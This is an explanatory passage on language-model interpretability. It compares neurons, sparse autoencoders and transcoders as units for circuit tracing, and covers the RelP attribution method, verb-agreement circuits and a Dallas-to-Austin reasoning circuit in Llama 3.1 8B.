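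Both methods leave an error, which for an SAE is h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the features don't reproduce. To keep the model's behaviour exactly the same, researchers have to add this error back as an extra term, which has no interpretation. If an important part of a calculation falls into the error, a list of active features will miss it.

A small error doesn't guarantee the right explanation either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a small logical model whose calculation is known. Cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a calculation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step calculations, which matched the outputs but left out the intermediate steps.

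### Transcoder features that match neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. It examines 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, all of which have gated neurons. A feature counts as a match if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. A gated neuron has two read directions, so the comparison uses their sum or difference, depending on the sign of the activation. Matching features are a minority of each transcoder's dictionary, but in late layers they account for roughly half or more of all feature activations.

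They also seem to be the most dependable part of what transcoders learn. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers trained two transcoders with about a million features each, starting from different random weights. Only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and nearly half of those matched neurons. The layer itself has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if positive and negative activations count separately. So although each transcoder was much larger than the layer, the two shared only slightly more features than the layer has units.

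Transcoder features represented specific phrases better than neurons did. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. In that text, the feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time. Neurons chosen the same way almost never did, even though they separated the phrases from other text very well in the original probing test. Single neurons for "social security" in Pythia had the same weakness.

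### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues asked whether SAEs give smaller circuits than neurons do. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The score is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect form.

They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this score, kept the top ones, and mean-ablated the others. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's ability remains:

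faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else. The same ratio, which they call completeness, should then be 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task alone.

Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the output matrix, which are neurons in the usual sense. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because each neuron writes to nearly all of the 4,096 output coordinates, so preserving one neuron's effect could require keeping thousands of them. Those coordinates also aren't a privileged basis.

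This left neurons slightly behind SAEs. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by improving the ranking. The standard method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's effect by averaging the gradient of the score over several steps between two versions of a sentence, such as "The parent" and "The parents". It can be noisy in deep models. Their alternative, RelP, needs only one gradient:

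estimated effect = change in the neuron's activation × gradient of the score in a simplified model

The simplified model removes some of the real model's nonlinearity by treating the normalisation divisor and the attention weights as constants. It also holds SiLU's gate at its value for the current token, so a gated neuron becomes a constant times the product of its two weighted sums, g and u. Both sums depend on the input, and an ordinary gradient would count their joint effect twice, so RelP divides the gradient by two.

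With this ranking, about 200 neurons (counted separately at each token position) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons matched SAEs. The simplification affects only which neurons are selected, because the final tests used the original model. Gemma 2 2B and 9B showed much the same pattern.

The result compares neurons and SAEs on one fairly narrow kind of task, and it is more informative about the number of neurons than about the connections between them. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead, they still needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. A diagram of that size is too large for anyone to read, unlike the quotation circuit, which has nine connections.

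Whether neurons or transcoders do better depends on the measure. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, researchers kept only the strongest neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B and added a small learned correction. This method matched the full model's predictions better than transcoders did but reproduced the layer's output less accurately, so some of what transcoders reproduce seems to have little influence on predictions. For tracing circuits, however, one widely used set of transcoders scored better than neurons at the circuit sizes researchers normally use.

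### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier work with cross-layer transcoders had found features for the intermediate answer, Texas, in another model. If neurons are good units of analysis, tracing them should reveal a similar route from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

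The automatic method selected 257 neurons. Using descriptions a language model had written for each neuron, the researchers picked 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six clusters: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3).

They tested the clusters by steering, which means multiplying the neurons' activations by a chosen number while the model answers. For five of the six clusters, steering changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the cluster's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, for example, the model named a different state's capital.

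Steering the "state" cluster, unlike the others, did not change the top answer. The model may go from Dallas to Texas without using the general idea of a state, or neurons outside the cluster may supply the same information. The descriptions may also correctly identify what activates these neurons but not what they do in this question. The steering test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

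One neuron in the "say a capital" cluster, neuron 8079 in layer 23, had a surprisingly large effect. It activates negatively on "is" in sentences about state capitals. When Arora and colleagues scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions, they could make the model answer most of them with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that the neuron helps with the second step, from a state to its capital, though it may also do other things.

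### Why small circuits can contain unreadable neurons

Some neurons fit the names of their clusters only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". These neurons can be useful for the Dallas question without being dedicated to Dallas or Austin. The 23 neurons also make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions were meaningful.

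A narrow task can make a polysemantic neuron look simple. Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns and also to chess openings. In sentences about parents, athletes and managers, chess never comes up, so the neuron seems to detect only plurals. A circuit for verb agreement would rightly include it and could be perfectly faithful, but "plural" would still be an incomplete description of the neuron.

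Unreadable codes can give smaller circuits than readable ones. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the local code needs 16 neurons and the dense code needs only 4, so we would pick the dense code if we judged by circuit size, although none of its neurons has a clear meaning.

There is some direct evidence that neurons in gated models are clearer at high activations than at lower ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* automatically tests how well a unit's examples can be told apart from other units' examples. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest examples, but noticeably worse on examples from their whole range. For instance, when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active and none was specific to red, whereas transcoder features that combined two to four neurons were.

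Ablation can mislead here as well. A commenter on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suspected, but had not tested, that circuits of ordinary neurons might have the same problem as pruned sparse models. When researchers ablate many neurons at once, important effects can cancel out, leaving a small set that appears to do the whole task. The risk is probably smaller for Arora and colleagues, because they ranked neurons by their estimated effects and did not search for the set that gave the best score.

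### Whether the result applies to GELU neurons

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 both have gated neurons, so the comparison with SAEs gives little direct evidence about GPT-2 or Pythia. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may explain part of their result by letting a layer hold more features while keeping its activity sparse. If so, the same method should find larger circuits in models with plain GELU neurons.

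Gating and model size are both reasons to expect a difference. Unlike a GELU neuron, a gated neuron can check for a concept along two read directions, and it can serve as two units, one for each sign of its activation. Llama 3.1 8B also has about 459,000 neurons, compared with 36,864 in GPT-2 small, so more features could have their own neurons even if gating didn't help.

The evidence from GELU models is inconclusive. Google DeepMind's team could not explain how most of the neurons in Pythia 2.8B contribute to recalling an athlete's sport, but in any model, recalling facts may need more neurons than verb agreement does. The quotation circuit is small and has GELU neurons, but it comes from a model whose training forced nearly all of its weights to zero.

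Researchers could easily adapt RelP for a direct test by freezing the gate Φ(z) at its value for the current token, which turns a GELU neuron into a constant times z. They would not need to halve the gradient, because the neuron has only one weighted sum. Running the agreement task on two models that differ only in whether their neurons are gated would separate the effect of gating from the effects of size and training data.
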